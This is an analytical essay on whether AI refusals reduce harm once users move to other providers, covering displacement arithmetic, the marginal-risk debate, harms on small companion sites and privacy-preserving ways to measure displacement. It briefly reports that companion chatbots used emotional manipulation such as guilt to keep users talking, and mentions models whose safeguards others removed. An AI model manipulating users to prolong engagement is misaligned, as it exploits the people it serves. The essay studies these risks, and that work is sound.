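The result also depends on how much harm B's answers do. If each does *k* times as much harm as one of A's, total harm after the change is 6,000 + 27,000 · *k*. B's answers could do more harm than A's if, for example, B also posts the reviews. Total harm equals the original 50,000 when *k* is about 1.63, and is 20% higher when *k* is 2. If B's answers do half as much harm as A's, total harm falls by 61%.

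Training a model to refuse helps less when the provider was already strict. If A had fulfilled only 30% of requests before the training, the total would have risen from 30,000 to 33,000, because the people who left moved from a provider that usually refused their requests to one that usually fulfilled them.

A will rarely know how many of the 40,000 missing attempts moved. With *d* for the displacement rate and equal harm per request,

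*fulfilled requests after = 6,000 + 0.9 × 40,000 · d = 6,000 + 36,000 · d*

The total therefore ranges from 6,000, if every missing attempt stopped, to 42,000, if every one moved. Even the upper limit is below 50,000, so A can conclude that fulfilled requests fell even if it doesn't know the displacement rate, but the drop could be anywhere from 16% to 88%. The upper limit also covers attempts that continue at A in disguise, as long as A fulfills no more than 90% of those.

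These limits assume that A would otherwise have kept receiving 100,000 attempts a week, and they are only as accurate as the figure for harm. If B's answers do twice as much harm, the total is 6,000 + 72,000 · *d*, and harm rises if more than 61% of the missing attempts moved to B. A would then need to measure displacement to tell whether its refusals helped.

### The argument that refusals achieve little

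A's refusal may seem pointless if the user can get the same answer from B a minute later. A version of this argument comes from the debate over open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of these models as how much they increase misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. For example, an open-weight model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but Wikipedia may give it too.

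To estimate marginal risk, they propose describing the threat, the existing risk and the existing defenses, then asking what the model adds, how easily society could defend against it, and which assumptions the answer depends on. They found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse omitted part of this analysis. Their preliminary analysis found low marginal risk from automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had tools for that, but considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible, and that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

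Kapoor and colleagues wrote about whether to release models, but AI companies have applied similar reasoning to their own safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' safety policies referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax a safeguard if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, because the rival's release would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk". OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic likewise writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that from society's perspective "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole".

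These policies concern catastrophic or severe harm, such as biological weapons, and cover much more than refusals, but the reasoning also applies to fake reviews. If every refused attempt moved to B, and B fulfilled as many of them as A used to, with the same harm from each, A's refusals would not change the total harm.

### Friction, weaker substitutes and responsibility

In practice, some people don't switch to an alternative. Williams and colleagues point out that a person has to know about the alternative and be able to switch to it easily, and that moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can take considerable effort. They didn't measure this, but the study of blocked adult websites supports their argument, since ten of every 100 hours of use ended even though free, very similar sites stayed open.

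However, friction mostly stops people with weak motives, who may have been doing little harm. In the example, the people who stopped account for 5,000 fulfilled requests. If they were all pranksters whose reviews did a fifth of the average harm, their stopping prevents only as much harm as 1,000 average requests would have done.

The alternative may also be less capable, as open-source models were in Kireyev and Vitorino's estimates, so a refusal that doesn't stop someone may still leave them with a worse answer. That matters for a difficult cyberattack but hardly for a fake product review, which a weak model can write well enough. For some purposes, though, the less restricted model works better. Kapoor and colleagues note that people can adapt open-weight image models to produce sexual pictures of a particular person, which makes these models more dangerous for this purpose than earlier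 tools.

Even if someone already uses model B, a refusal by model A can matter. Williams and colleagues describe how two models with different strengths may enable more harm together than either does alone. If A is better at planning a fraud and B will write the messages, A's refusal takes away its help with the planning.

A different reply is that A is responsible for what it does, whatever B does. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who breathes in asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would cause the disease. Each owner could truthfully say that their own precautions would not have saved the worker, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each liable. This reply supports the standard that A should not help, whatever the displacement rate, but it can't support a claim that A's refusals reduced harm.

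In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes the related complaint that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else releases one first. He compares this to the excuse that "they started it". Anthropic answers that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delaying when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

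A provider's refusals are also more useful when its competitors refuse too. If B in the example began to refuse as often as A, the two would fulfill 6,000 + 3,000 = 9,000 requests instead of 33,000, assuming nobody moved to a third provider. But if each company uses the other's permissiveness as its reason not to refuse, neither will start. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns of this outcome, in which each company acts recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

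Small increases in risk can also add up. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes between measuring risk against a fixed historical standard and measuring marginal risk. Suppose companies accept any change that adds no more than 5% to the current total risk. After 14 increases of 5% each, the total has nearly doubled (1.05<sup>14</sup> = 1.98). A comparison with the original level would have revealed the increase. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging each open-weight release only by what it adds to the previous one.

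The marginal-risk argument is a good reason to measure what happens at other providers, but it doesn't justify assuming that refusals are useless. It is strongest for easy tasks that many well-known products will do. It is weakest where the best model is much better than the alternatives or where most people have only a passing interest in the task.

### When users move somewhere worse

A restriction can also harm the people it was meant to protect by sending them to products with fewer safeguards. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found examples among the small companion sites that recruited users after Character.AI's age limit. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI, could read every conversation there, although the site described them to users as encrypted and private. Users had also uploaded photos, about a third of which the site had labeled "intimate". OpenCharacter let people connect models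 whose safeguards other people had removed. Many sites required only a ticked box as proof of age, and some offered characters built around self-harm or coercion.

Suppose 1,000 teenagers lose access to a companion app, of whom 700 stop using such apps and 300 move to a small site where they chat as much as before. Total harm rises if the new site does more than 1,000 / 300 = 3.3 times as much harm to each of them. In general, when a restriction cuts people off completely and the alternative gives them everything they had before, harm rises if

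*h<sub>B</sub> / h<sub>A</sub> > 1 / d*

Nobody has measured this ratio for companion apps. The larger apps aren't necessarily safe either, so a teenager who moved from Character.AI to a small site may have gone from one risky product to another. The Bureau cites an analysis by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, which covered 1,200 goodbyes on the six most downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI. In 37.4% of the replies, the companion used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, to keep the user talking.

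Averages can also hide who is worse off. The 300 who move may be the most attached or the loneliest, and the new site may harm them more than it would harm a typical user. A company that restricts companionship should therefore look separately at users who showed signs of distress before the change.

Cristina López G., who has researched harmful chatbots, doubts that banning the small sites one by one would work. "You don't eliminate demand," López told the Bureau, adding that some users teach each other to build chatbots without safeguards. Developers also have a reason to keep age checks weak. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app, said stronger checks would drive users away.

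### What to report with a claimed fall

Companies often publish safety figures that outsiders can't interpret. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave the referral count without a figure for any earlier quarter or the number of users it came from. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't said which measurements it will include.

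A provider that claims its training reduced a kind of request should publish at least:

- the date on which each model changed, and any new filters, bans, prices or products from the same period
- the number of attempts, fulfilled requests, conversations and users, before and after the change and in the same months of the previous year
- the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate before and after, measured on conversations that include disguised requests
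- how many of the people who used to ask still do, how many use the product without asking, how many have left, and how many the company banned
- the lowest and highest totals of fulfilled requests that are consistent with the missing attempts, along with the assumptions about other providers

Absolute numbers are essential because a 40% fall could mean 40 fewer attempts or 40,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes a similar point by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks. If deaths from each rose by 5%, the rise in heart attack deaths would be much worse, because heart attacks kill far more people.

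In the example, A could write: "Detected attempts fell from 100,000 to 60,000 a week, and our model now fulfills 10% of them instead of 50%. We don't know what happened to the other 40,000. If other products fulfill up to 90% of such requests, people still get between 6,000 and 42,000 answers a week."

A company that relies on the marginal-risk argument should also give its evidence about competitors. Anthropic's current policy requires part of this if the company judges the industry's overall risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by what other developers are doing. It must then report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to promote regulation. If the argument played a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.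 These requirements don't include an estimate of how many people would turn to a competitor after a refusal.

### Measuring displacement and protecting privacy

Researchers could measure displacement most directly by recording how a panel of volunteers uses several AI products. This would also intrude most on each person's privacy, because conversations may include medical questions, an employer's documents and messages from friends who never agreed to take part. Software on the volunteer's own device could label each conversation and send researchers only weekly totals, but then nobody could check the labels.

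Providers could send weekly counts of attempts to an independent body, using the same definitions. If provider A's count fell by 40,000 and provider B's rose by 30,000 in the same week, users had probably moved many of their attempts from A to B. No conversation would leave either company, so the privacy risk is low. A count of three attempts from one small town could still point to particular people, but the body could withhold small counts or add random noise. Noise of about 100 attempts would barely affect a change of 30,000.

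Total counts can't show whether the same people moved. To find out, companies would have to match accounts, perhaps by comparing scrambled email addresses, and this could create a shared list of people suspected of misuse. Some companies accept a similar risk to fight the worst abuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, argues that stopping online predators requires coordination across many organizations and links to Lantern, a program through which technology companies share signals about suspicious accounts. Such a list would be much harder to justify for fake reviews.

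In a staggered rollout, A would introduce the refusals in some regions before others, in random order, and compare the regions' total attempts across all providers. This requires only regional counts, but providers must know roughly where users are, and users become part of an experiment without their individual consent. The result may also be imprecise. Suppose A has 20 regions and starts with ten, and attempts per region normally vary by about 10%. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the 10% fall in total attempts in the example would be barely detectable.

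Surveys of people who left are cheap, but an email asking where someone now gets fake reviews would reveal to anyone who saw it that A had flagged that person. A could send the same general survey to everyone who leaves and to a random sample of current users, some of whom may have moved only their refused requests. It could also protect the answers with a method called randomized response. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If *m* is the share who took a refused request to another product, then

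*share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5 · m*

Suppose 1,000 people who used to ask A for fake reviews reply, and 87.5% answer "yes". Then *m* is 75%, with a margin of error of about 4 points, although A can't tell whether any particular "yes" is true. A direct question would have a margin of under 3 points if everyone answered honestly. The result is a share of people, not attempts, so A would also have to ask how often they now make such requests.
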